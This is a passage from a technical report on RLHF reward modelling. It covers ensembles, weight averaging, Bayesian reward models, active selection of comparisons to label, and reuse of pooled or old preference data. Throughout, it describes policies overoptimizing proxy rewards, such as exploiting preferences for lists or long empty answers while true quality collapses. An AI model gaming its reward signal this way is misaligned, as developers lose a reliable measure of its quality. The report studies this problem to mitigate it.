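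The effective size of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured each member's error against another reward model. They prove that independent noise in such a reference model looks exactly like an error shared by all members.

Their second audit avoids this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. Five reward models each scored 32 solutions per problem from a small language model, and the team tested all 31 combinations of the reward models. On the 120 test problems, the mean of all five picked a correct solution 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the single model that had done best on separate data. Four other ways of combining the scores ranged from 9.2% to 10.8%, too close to the mean's result to distinguish from it. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%, because most problems had no correct solution among the 32. The mean of all five beat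 the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The audit covers only one task and one weak solver, but it gives no reason to choose a more complex rule than the mean.

Models from different developers aren't independent enough either. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Kohli in which nine leading language-model judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the average judgement of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

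### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of $k$ reward models takes $k$ times the training, memory and scoring work of one. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) couldn't run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models, because all three had to be in memory during training. They compared two designs that need less memory. Let $M$ be the number of parameters in the main network, $L$ the number in a final layer, and $A$ the number in a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of trainable weights added to the network's layers.

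| Design | Parameters | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | $k(M+L)$ | All weights |
| Several heads on one network | $M+kL$ | The final layer |
| Low-rank adapters | $M+kL+kA$ | The final layer and the adapters |

Adapters are often less than 1% the size of the network, so adding three to a 7-billion-parameter model brings the total to at most about 7.2 billion parameters, compared with 21 billion for three separate models. They save much less computation, because each adapter changes the network's internal states and scoring an answer therefore takes roughly one full pass per member, whereas several heads can share a single pass.

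Both efficient ensemble designs beat a single reward model when GPT-4 judged the answers. After PPO, the adapter ensemble averaged 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and the several-heads ensemble averaged 4.20 ± 0.10. This order would be expected if members that share almost all their parameters also share their errors, but the difference is about the size of the uncertainty. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward did about as well as using the mean alone.

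Adapters can also end up too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that an ordinary adapter ensemble estimated its uncertainty poorly. They added a training term that makes the adapters' weight matrices point in different directions, then subtracted the standard deviation of the members' rewards from the reward and kept the usual KL penalty. This reduced overoptimization as measured by gold reward models. But adapters with different weights can still make the same errors, and adapters on the same network share its pretraining.

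Averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores produces a single model, which removes the extra computation needed to score with several. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints, and averaged their weights. This works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network have weights close enough that the averaged model is usually at least as accurate as the individual models are on average.

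Weight averaging also reduces memorisation of wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model fitted the flipped labels less closely than an ensemble that averaged scores, and was more accurate on answers by new models. In their simplified theory, a feature that a training run learns with probability $p$ gets weight $p$ when scores are averaged but $p^2$ when model weights are averaged. Averaging model weights instead of scores therefore reduces the weight of a feature that one run in ten learns from 0.1 to 0.01, but reduces that of a feature that nine in ten learn only from 0.9 to 0.81.

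A policy trained on the average of six models beat one trained on the best single model up to 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data, so this result is weak evidence about human preferences. True quality, as estimated by a larger reward model, still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise peak quality.

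The most valuable source of diversity is pretraining from separate initialisations, but the weights of models pretrained this way can't simply be averaged. Weight averaging also doesn't suppress shortcuts that all the runs share. If every run learns to score lists higher, then $p = 1$ and the preference keeps its full weight.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number, usually with a single network. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) does this after ordinary training. It estimates how far the adapter weights could move without fitting the comparisons much worse, and how much that would change each answer's score. It then lowers the reward for answers with uncertain scores.

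More recent designs build the uncertainty into training. In the non-negative model by Duan and colleagues, the strength of each factor in an answer and the weight of that factor in the score are both random. The random strengths represent aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because people disagree or waver, and the random weights represent epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that infers a distribution of rewards from a few examples supplied with the prompt, so a developer can change the target preference without retraining.

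These methods don't need several large networks, and Duan and colleagues report less overoptimization than with strong baselines. But the methods' uncertainty estimates still come from one pretrained network and one set of labels. If the network scores a long, empty answer as if it were thorough, every score in the distribution can be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that other uncertainty methods may fail as ensembles do unless they account for how far an answer is from the training data.

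### An ensemble or more labels

The first few extra reward models are much cheaper than the labels they could replace. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over 50,000 comparisons, with answers of 500 tokens each, takes about $2\times10^{18}$ operations, or roughly an hour and a half on a modern graphics processor. At $3 an hour, four extra reward models cost less than $20, about the price of three comparisons at the copywriter's rate estimated earlier.

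With an error correlation of 0.5, combining five models cuts the error variance by a factor of 1.67. If the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons, which is optimistic, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 6,700 more to get the same reduction, and they would cost about $37,000. The developer could keep reducing the variance by buying more comparisons, whereas adding more models would reduce it by at most another sixth.

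Large reward models change this comparison because of the computing needed to run them. Scoring an answer with five reward models the size of the policy takes more computing than one training update on that answer, so a developer may do better with one larger reward model. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining reached a win rate of 85.0% on Reddit summaries, while a single 3-billion-parameter model, with slightly fewer parameters in total, reached 85.3%. On the conversation task, the ensemble did better, with 79.2% against 77.9%. It is reasonable to try a larger pretrained model first where one is freely available, and an ensemble of larger models can still improve the results.

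An ensemble is therefore worth paying for when labels are noisy or expensive and its members disagree about the policy's new answers. Developers may also be able to use those disagreements to choose which pairs to label next. When the members agree with each other but people disagree with them, the money should go to labels. A developer can check for this by asking people to judge a few hundred of the trained policy's highest-scoring answers. If people dislike the lists that all five models rewarded, the developer should buy comparisons between answers with lists and equally good answers without them.

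## Choosing which comparisons to label

When the members of an ensemble disagree about a pair of answers, labeling that pair should improve the reward model more than labeling a random pair. Active learning applies this idea by having an algorithm choose which comparisons people label. At the copywriter's rate estimated earlier, 100,000 comparisons cost about $560,000, so reaching the same result with a tenth as many would save about half a million dollars. Some experiments have found savings of that size, but others have found none.

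### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an ensemble predicts, on average, a 50% chance that people will prefer the first answer in each of two pairs. For one pair, every member predicts an even split, perhaps because the answers are two equally good poems. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and a label would be as random as a coin toss. For the other pair, half the members predict 95% and half predict 5%. They all predict a clear preference but differ on which answer it favors. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a single label would remove much of it.

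Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose comparisons by their expected information. For an ensemble of $J$ members it is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p_j$ is one member's prediction and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. The first term is the total uncertainty in bits, and the second is the aleatoric part. When every member predicts 50%, $I = 1 - 1 = 0$. When half predict 95% and half 5%, each member's own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so $I \approx 0.71$.

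These figures are only as reliable as the ensemble. If every member confidently scores lists too high because they all learned from the same data, the expected information from comparing a list with a better answer is close to zero, and the algorithm would never send that comparison to a labeller.

### What each rule would choose

The table shows four pairs for which an ensemble splits into two equal halves.

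| Pair | First half predicts | Second half predicts | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.203 | 0.71 bits |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.040 | 0.12 bits |
| 4 | 99% | 65% | 82% | 0.029 | 0.17 bits |

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It can't distinguish between pairs 1, 2 and 3, so it may waste a label on pair 1. Ensemble variance and expected information both rank pair 2 first, but variance ranks pair 3 next, while expected information ranks pair 4 next.

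Thompson sampling looks for good answers instead of informative pairs. Suppose a prompt has four answers, and the ensemble again splits in half.

| Answer | Score from first half | Score from second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

Comparing C with D would give 0.72 bits, and comparing A with B only 0.16, so both the variance rule and the information rule select C and D. But every model in the ensemble already scores C and D lowest. Double Thompson sampling picks a model at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats this with other random models until it gets a different answer. Here it selects A and B, the comparison that matters for finding the best answer.

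Optimal design, a method from the statistics of planning experiments, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and picks comparisons that narrow down the weights. Let $z$ be the difference between two answers' features, and let $F$ be the total information from the comparisons so far. The uncertainty about a new pair's reward gap is then proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top F^{-1} z}$. G-optimal design chooses comparisons to reduce the largest such uncertainty, while D-optimal design chooses them to shrink the whole region of plausible weights.

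In the earlier example with two features, the answers in nearly all the comparisons differed only in the second feature, so either design would next pick a pair that differs in the first. The two designs are nearly the same if developers choose one pair at a time. The D-optimal choice maximises $p(1-p)\,z^\top F^{-1}z$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of preferring the first answer, so it gives less weight to pairs with a predictable winner.

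### The record up to 2024

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to label for simulated robots and Atari games. Gleave and Irving report that this reduced the labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks, though the benefit varied a lot from task to task.

Gleave and Irving then tried active learning on a language task, using the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Each time, their algorithm drew 16 existing comparisons at random and chose one to label. They tested uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a form of Thompson sampling on a reward model with 417 million parameters. After 4,096 labels, none of the three methods had produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

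To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and used it to label comparisons, so that the probability of each label was known. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was a poor guide to its errors, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. If disagreement and error were both normally distributed, then at that correlation the most disputed of 16 pairs would have an expected error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for a pair chosen by a perfect measure of error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model.

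Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported a much more favourable result in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They generated 100 answers to each prompt with Gemini Nano, a small language model, and tested different rules for choosing two of them to compare. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the labeller. Its labels were noisy enough that labelling the same pair twice gave the same result only 62% of the time on average. The team then used the reward model trained under each rule to pick the best of 100 answers to new prompts, and measured how often the simulator preferred that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

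Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000 labels. A rule that maximised variance did very well early but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting answers that earlier labels had shown to be poor, as in the example of C and D.

They also tried Boltzmann exploration, which favours answers that a single reward model scores highly. It was the best of the rules that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it. The ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as the single model did, so its advantage probably came from its uncertainty estimates.

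This report covers two other methods from 2024 mainly through later tests of them. One, by Das and colleagues, picks the pair with the most uncertain reward gap, which is a greedy version of optimal design. They prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features.

Muldrew and colleagues designed their active selection method for DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are most unpredictable, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies. The experiments trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges as labellers. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

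Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in scores on general tests. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from random pairs with a safety-focused judge, its average score on these tests changed by −9.6 ± 15.9 points. The spread is wide because some of the random runs collapsed. With active selection, the change was 0.1 ± 0.4 points. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for two of the other models.

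Oh and colleagues call the method uncertainty-based, but its second step selects pairs on which the policy already strongly favours one response. They didn't test rules that use ensemble disagreement. The 20-fold delay matters less with human labellers, since extra computing on small models costs little compared with a five-minute human judgement.

### Ten times fewer labels at Google DeepMind

The largest claimed saving comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026). It compares four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with up to 200,000 labels, one per prompt. The labels were simulated by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

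| Algorithm | Source of the answers | Updates | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | After all the labels are in | Two random answers |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy | Retraining after every 25,600 labels | Two random answers |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The two answers out of 16 with the highest variance in predicted preference |

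In online training, the policy's win rate was known to collapse after some number of batches. Developers could delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate, or go back to an earlier version of the policy, but both remedies gave a worse result.

Asghari and colleagues solved this with what they call an affirmative nudge. The basic update changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to a signal, $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer that answer. If $p$ is 0.7 for one answer in a pair, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number $\epsilon$ to both. If, for illustration, $\epsilon$ is 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

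The team shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that making an answer less likely shifts probability to other text, some of which may be nonsense. The team generated answers by choosing among the five most probable tokens at each step, so the nudge pulls the policy back towards text it was already likely to produce.

Information-directed exploration also needs uncertainty estimates. To get them, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model's main network. In each pair, one network keeps its random starting weights and the other trains on the comparisons. Adding a pair's outputs to the reward model's ordinary score gives one ensemble member's score. The trained network can learn to offset its random partner on familiar answers, so the members come to agree on those, but they have not been trained to agree on unfamiliar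 ones. The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

For each prompt, the algorithm computes the variance of the members' predictions for all 120 possible pairs of 16 answers, and sends the pair with the highest variance to the labeller. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a person's choice between them would give almost no information about the right answer. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

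With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict that 1 million labels would match 1 billion offline, a 1,000-fold saving. That figure is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each algorithm's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, and extended the curves. The offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times more labels than anyone used in the experiment.

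The prediction is also sensitive to the fit. With curves of this form, the number of offline labels needed to match the new method grows as a power of the number the new method uses. That power is about 2.2 if matching 20,000 of the new method's labels takes 200,000 offline labels and matching 1 million takes 1 billion. If the power were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

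### How much comes from choosing pairs

The tenfold saving combines several changes. Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration best isolates the effect of choosing pairs, because both update after every 64 labels and draw each pair from 16 answers by the current policy. Online RLHF picks a random pair to label, while information-directed exploration picks the highest-variance pair. Their reward models also end in slightly different networks, but switching to the more complex kind didn't help the other algorithms.

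Information-directed exploration did better, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains. But they show the separate gains only as curves and don't state how many labels online RLHF needed to match the offline result, so the tenfold figure shouldn't be credited to active learning alone.

The gap between offline and online RLHF also reflects more than the value of fresh answers. The online algorithm has the affirmative nudge, which the offline one lacks. It also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline algorithm uses random pairs. For every batch of labelled prompts, the online algorithm trains on a second batch without labels. Developers could try some of these changes with a fixed set of comparisons, so part of the saving may not require online collection.

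The reward model was essential. When the team updated the policy directly from the labels instead, it performed somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online version.

Fresh answers can also be the wrong ones to compare. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses algorithms that explore by favouring answers whose rewards are uncertain. Suppose a prompt has one good answer with a reward of 1 and two bad ones with a reward of 0. If the first comparisons happen to miss the good answer, the policy can keep trying the bad ones because their rewards relative to the good one are still uncertain. The two bad answers are then compared with each other, which never shows how either compares with the good one.

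Li and Yan prove that one published algorithm has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck in this way. The number of rounds the algorithm can waste grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to the strength of the KL penalty, and is about 11,000 when the ratio is 10. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified setting with no prompts.

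### Clear winners or near ties

The most informative comparison may not be the most useful one for training a policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, using about 60,000 prompts, answers from 30 open language models and an AI judge as the labeller. They trained a policy by DPO and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset. Both started from the supervised version of Tülu 3, which averaged 50.6 on four policy tests and scored 29.0 on RewardBench 2. The table gives the gains over these scores in points.

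| Rule | Pair it selects | Answers judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four and one of the other three | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | The best and the worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers by a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Infomax | The most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
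| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may be best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good answer and its strongest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be best and one that may be worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues devised the last two rules. DPO produced a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule than with 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for their claim of needing one-sixth of the data. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise.

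Double Thompson sampling, which clearly did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, did worse than random choice here. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to find the best of 100 answers, so it had to tell good answers apart. DPO instead learns from the contrast between the two answers in each pair, and two strong answers offer little contrast. The result also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, both double Thompson sampling and random choice did remarkably well once the datasets were large.

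DeltaQwen produced the highest policy gain without using any labels. It always ranks a 32-billion-parameter model's answer above a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. Its reward model was by far the worst, and its policies performed much worse with IPO and SimPO. Still, its success with DPO suggests that much of the benefit of the new rules comes from training on large contrasts, and only part from learning what the judge prefers. If an ensemble predicts a winner with 99% confidence, the label provides at most 0.08 bits of information on average.

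Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but their method brought no improvement. The difference in results may come from the pool of answers, since answers from 30 models of very different strength contain more real gaps in quality than several answers from one policy.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite, because they have a different goal. They want a reward model that predicts the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a pool. Once the confidence interval for a pair's reward gap lies entirely above or below zero, the winner is settled, and more labels on that pair are wasted even if the interval is wide. Their simpler algorithm therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

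$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated reward gap}|$$

This combines optimal design, which looks only at the width, with uncertainty sampling, which looks only at the estimated gap.

Their example has $d$ unrelated pairs. All but one have a reward gap of 1, and the last is a near tie with a gap of $\epsilon$. The rule of Das and colleagues labels all the pairs about equally often until the near tie is settled, which takes $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The new rule stops labelling the easy pairs early, so it needs only $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 labels for the first rule and 200 for the new one.

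Zhao and Jun also prove the first instance-dependent guarantee for this problem, for a more complex algorithm. The number of labels in this guarantee depends on how hard the actual pairs are, while earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They prove that the guarantee's main term is close to the minimum any method needs, provided no reward gap is very large.

They compared the simpler algorithm with random choice, uncertainty sampling, selective sampling (which takes the first sufficiently uncertain pair it finds), the rule of Das and colleagues, and D-optimal design, using human labels from Anthropic's data. Averaged over 50 runs, the simpler algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than all five. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The simpler algorithm also did better when the reward models picked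 the best of eight answers and two larger reward models judged the picks, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

A developer training a policy may not need a reward model that predicts every pair correctly. Near ties take the most labels, and getting one wrong does the least harm because the two answers are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun do not establish how improvements in their reward model affect the finished policy.

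A simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also supports comparing closely matched items. They gave 100 items hidden values and tried to recover those values from noisy comparisons. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, uses an idea from chess tournaments. After each round, it pairs items so that each has a predicted chance of winning near 50%. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, about 86% fewer than a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs, which needed more than 17,500 to do better.

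The saving is hard to transfer to RLHF because the simulation has no language model. There are only 4,950 possible pairs of 100 items, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair about three and a half times on average. In RLHF, almost every answer is new, and the reward model must generalise from one to another. Despite its name, Swiss InfoGain scores pairs by $p(1-p)$, which measures total uncertainty. It is a form of uncertainty sampling, which failed in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

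### Pools, noise and delay

Gleave and Irving's result differs from Dwaracherla and colleagues' partly because their algorithms had different comparisons to choose from. Gleave and Irving's picked from 16 existing comparisons at a time, while Dwaracherla and colleagues' could form 4,950 pairs from 100 new answers to each prompt. A fixed pool may contain few comparisons that are much more useful than average, and Gleave and Irving warned that their setup might understate the benefit of choosing for this reason. Zhao and Jun found a benefit even with a fixed pool, so new answers aren't strictly necessary.

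Zhao and Jun also had an easier problem than Gleave and Irving. They froze the language model and trained only a final linear layer, for which statistical theory provides usable confidence intervals. Dwaracherla and colleagues froze the main network too, and trained ten small networks on top of it. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the whole network, which makes reliable uncertainty estimates much harder to get. Asghari and colleagues offer the best evidence that active learning can work while the main network is also learning, but they tested it only with a simulated labeller.

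That matters because simulated labels are noisy in a convenient way. In both Google DeepMind experiments, the noise followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the simulator that supplied the labels also judged the results. People also make careless mistakes, which that model does not account for. If a labeller reverses 16% of choices by accident, the information expected from the disputed pair at the start of this section falls from 0.71 bits to 0.29.

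Noise that affects all pairs equally makes every label less valuable but hardly changes which pair is best to label. Noise does more damage when it varies between pairs, because a selection rule that can't separate label noise from the reward model's own uncertainty will select the noisiest pairs. Gleave and Irving suspected that this had happened with uncertainty sampling on their human data. Developers can also reduce noise by choosing who labels each pair. Zhao and Jun describe work by Liu and colleagues that extends optimal design to labellers with different expertise.

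Vendors' delivery schedules are another obstacle. Updating after every 64 labels would take about 310 rounds for 20,000 labels, but a contract with six weekly deliveries allows only six. Periodic RLHF fits such a contract better, but in Asghari and colleagues' version the first update comes after 25,600 labels. A developer who buys 20,000 labels in one delivery would therefore be doing offline RLHF.

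Large batches also make selection harder, because the algorithm has to choose thousands of pairs before it sees any of their labels. If the ensemble disagrees about the value of lists, the highest-ranked pairs may all test that one issue, when a few dozen labels would have been enough to settle it. Taking only one pair per prompt, as Asghari and colleagues did, gives some protection against this redundancy.

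Fast updates are still possible. If 64 labellers worked at the same time and took five minutes per comparison, 310 rounds would need about 26 hours of labelling, plus computing time. The developer would have to pay people to be available live and have the reward model and policy ready to update between rounds. A developer who can't arrange that could reasonably start by splitting one delivery between pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement and random pairs. They could then train one reward model on each type, using equal numbers of pairs, and compare the two models on fresh human judgements of the policy's answers.

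## Reusing labels and replacing some with AI judgements

Even well-chosen comparisons cost money, so developers also try to get more out of labels they already have, or have a language model do the labelling. Four practices are common, and each introduces a different kind of error.

| Practice | What it saves | New source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping labels from earlier training rounds | Buying a full set of labels every round | The labels describe answers the policy has stopped writing |
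| Pooling datasets made for other models | Most of the labelling | Unfamiliar answers, and labellers who followed different instructions |
| Filtering or extending existing labels | Training time, or further labels | A reward model's mistakes decide which labels count |
| Substituting AI labels | Nearly all of the wages | The AI judge's own consistent preferences |

### Why labels age

As training proceeds, a preference label may become less useful for training the reward model to judge the answers the policy writes now. The label is still accurate, since people who preferred one answer to another last month probably still do.

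Suppose half of the starting policy's answers contain a factual mistake, and only 5% do after training. At the start, half of random pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer, so many of the labels train the reward model to detect mistakes. After training, both answers are correct in about 90% of pairs, and the reward model has to rank them on clarity or depth, for which the old labels provide much less evidence. The policy may also have started exploiting a new fault that no old label penalises, such as the apologies mentioned earlier.

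Anthropic began repeating the whole cycle in 2022 because its reward models judged high-scoring answers poorly, which the team attributed to a lack of data on such answers (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*). Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for that model, an average of about 100,000 comparisons per stage. He treats Llama 2 and early versions of Claude as signs that on-policy data matter, but adds that the need for such data is not well documented. Each new stage also brought more labels, so the success of these models doesn't show how much of the benefit came from on-policy data.

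### Several rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues tested this with simulated labels. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxies 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared the latest policy's answers on 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They varied three decisions and ran nearly every combination with eight random seeds.

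| Decision | Option | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train on | Latest round only | Much better than a single round | Lowest |
| | A fixed-size sample from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest round only | Lowest |
| | All rounds pooled | Best | Longer reward-model training every round |
| Which reward model to optimise | The latest | About as good as combining the smaller models | One model in memory |
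| | Mean or minimum of all rounds' scores | Approached pooled labels, but only with the larger models | One more model in memory every round |
| | Average of all rounds' weights | About as good as the latest | One model in memory |
| Where the policy starts | The supervised model, every time | Most robust | Discards earlier optimisation |
| | The previous policy | Couldn't recover from overoptimization | Divergence accumulates |
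| | A blend of the previous policy and its own starting point | Steady improvement, but no rescue for the worst runs | Divergence accumulates |

The first round's policy fell to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores whichever labels the team used. Pooling helped most between 50 and 200 nats. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

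The fixed-size sample and the latest round both contain 1,000 comparisons, and mixing old labels with new ones brought only a slight gain. Pooling therefore probably did better mainly because it supplied 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. That advantage may be unusually large here, because Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than guessing below about 2,000 comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues' first round had only 1,000.

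Retraining on old labels costs far less than collecting new ones. If a developer collects 100,000 comparisons in each of 14 rounds and retrains on everything each time, the reward models process 10.5 million comparisons in total. At the computing cost estimated earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model, this costs less than $1,000, while one round of new labels at the copywriter's rate costs $560,000. The only good reason to discard old labels is therefore their quality, for instance if the instructions to labellers have changed.

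Whether to restart the policy is a harder choice. Policies that continued from the previous round had lost much of their variety, which gave later training little to learn from, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting again from the supervised model avoids this but discards whatever the earlier rounds achieved. Wolf and colleagues think the blend might catch up given more rounds or larger reward models.

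Ideally, the reward model would eventually stay the same when refitted to answers from the policy trained on it, but more rounds don't guarantee this. The standard convergence proof requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in those answers, but PPO can turn a small change in reward into a very different policy.

### Pooled datasets

Teams new to RLHF often don't collect human preference data. Lambert says many use AI feedback or existing reward models instead because collecting human data is so difficult. Others pool published preference data.

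The largest such effort is described by its makers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Quantity alone achieved nothing. In a test on an early version of the collection, 12 million further pairs with their original labels left the reward model no better than one trained on a small vetted set. The team therefore checked the labels, in a loop that they repeated eight times:

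1. People verify some pairs and language models label others. A reward model trains on the AI labels, and the human labels test it.
2. For each human-labelled pair, the system fetches similar pairs from the unverified pool. It fetches eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, and fewer if the model was right. A correct prediction made with 90% confidence brings in only one.
3. Several language models vote on the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

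This loop produced about a million pairs. The millions of remaining pairs went through an automatic filter. To pass, a pair's original label had to match the choice of a second reward model, trained only on the human-verified labels, and the choice of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the loop. Together, the two stages left 26 million pairs.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the dataset also beat that 70-billion-parameter model. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, although people didn't check the reversed labels. Benchmark gains may not improve the policies trained with a reward model,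 as the nearly flat PPO results for RewardBench 2 showed.

Liu and colleagues also measured what the people contributed. Each row below adds human-checked pairs to the same starting data.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and language models | 74.2 |

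The three groups of annotated pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgement may not be a real improvement. Labelling by language models alone added 0.1 points. People clearly beat the AI judges only when they had better information and tools, including some AI tools, and such labels presumably take much longer than five minutes each. The AI judges were also weaker than those available now, and the team couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of 2025 for labelling.

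A small, carefully made dataset can compete with much larger ones. NVIDIA used the 9,125 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference to build a reward model that averaged 71.6 on the same seven benchmarks. ArmoRM, trained on about 700,000 pairs, averaged 67.4, and another model trained on 2.4 million pairs averaged 67.1. But NVIDIA's model has 70 billion parameters, while the other two have 8 and 20 billion, so its size may explain much of the lead.

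Pooling also makes reward models more alike. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Such models would add little to one another in an ensemble.

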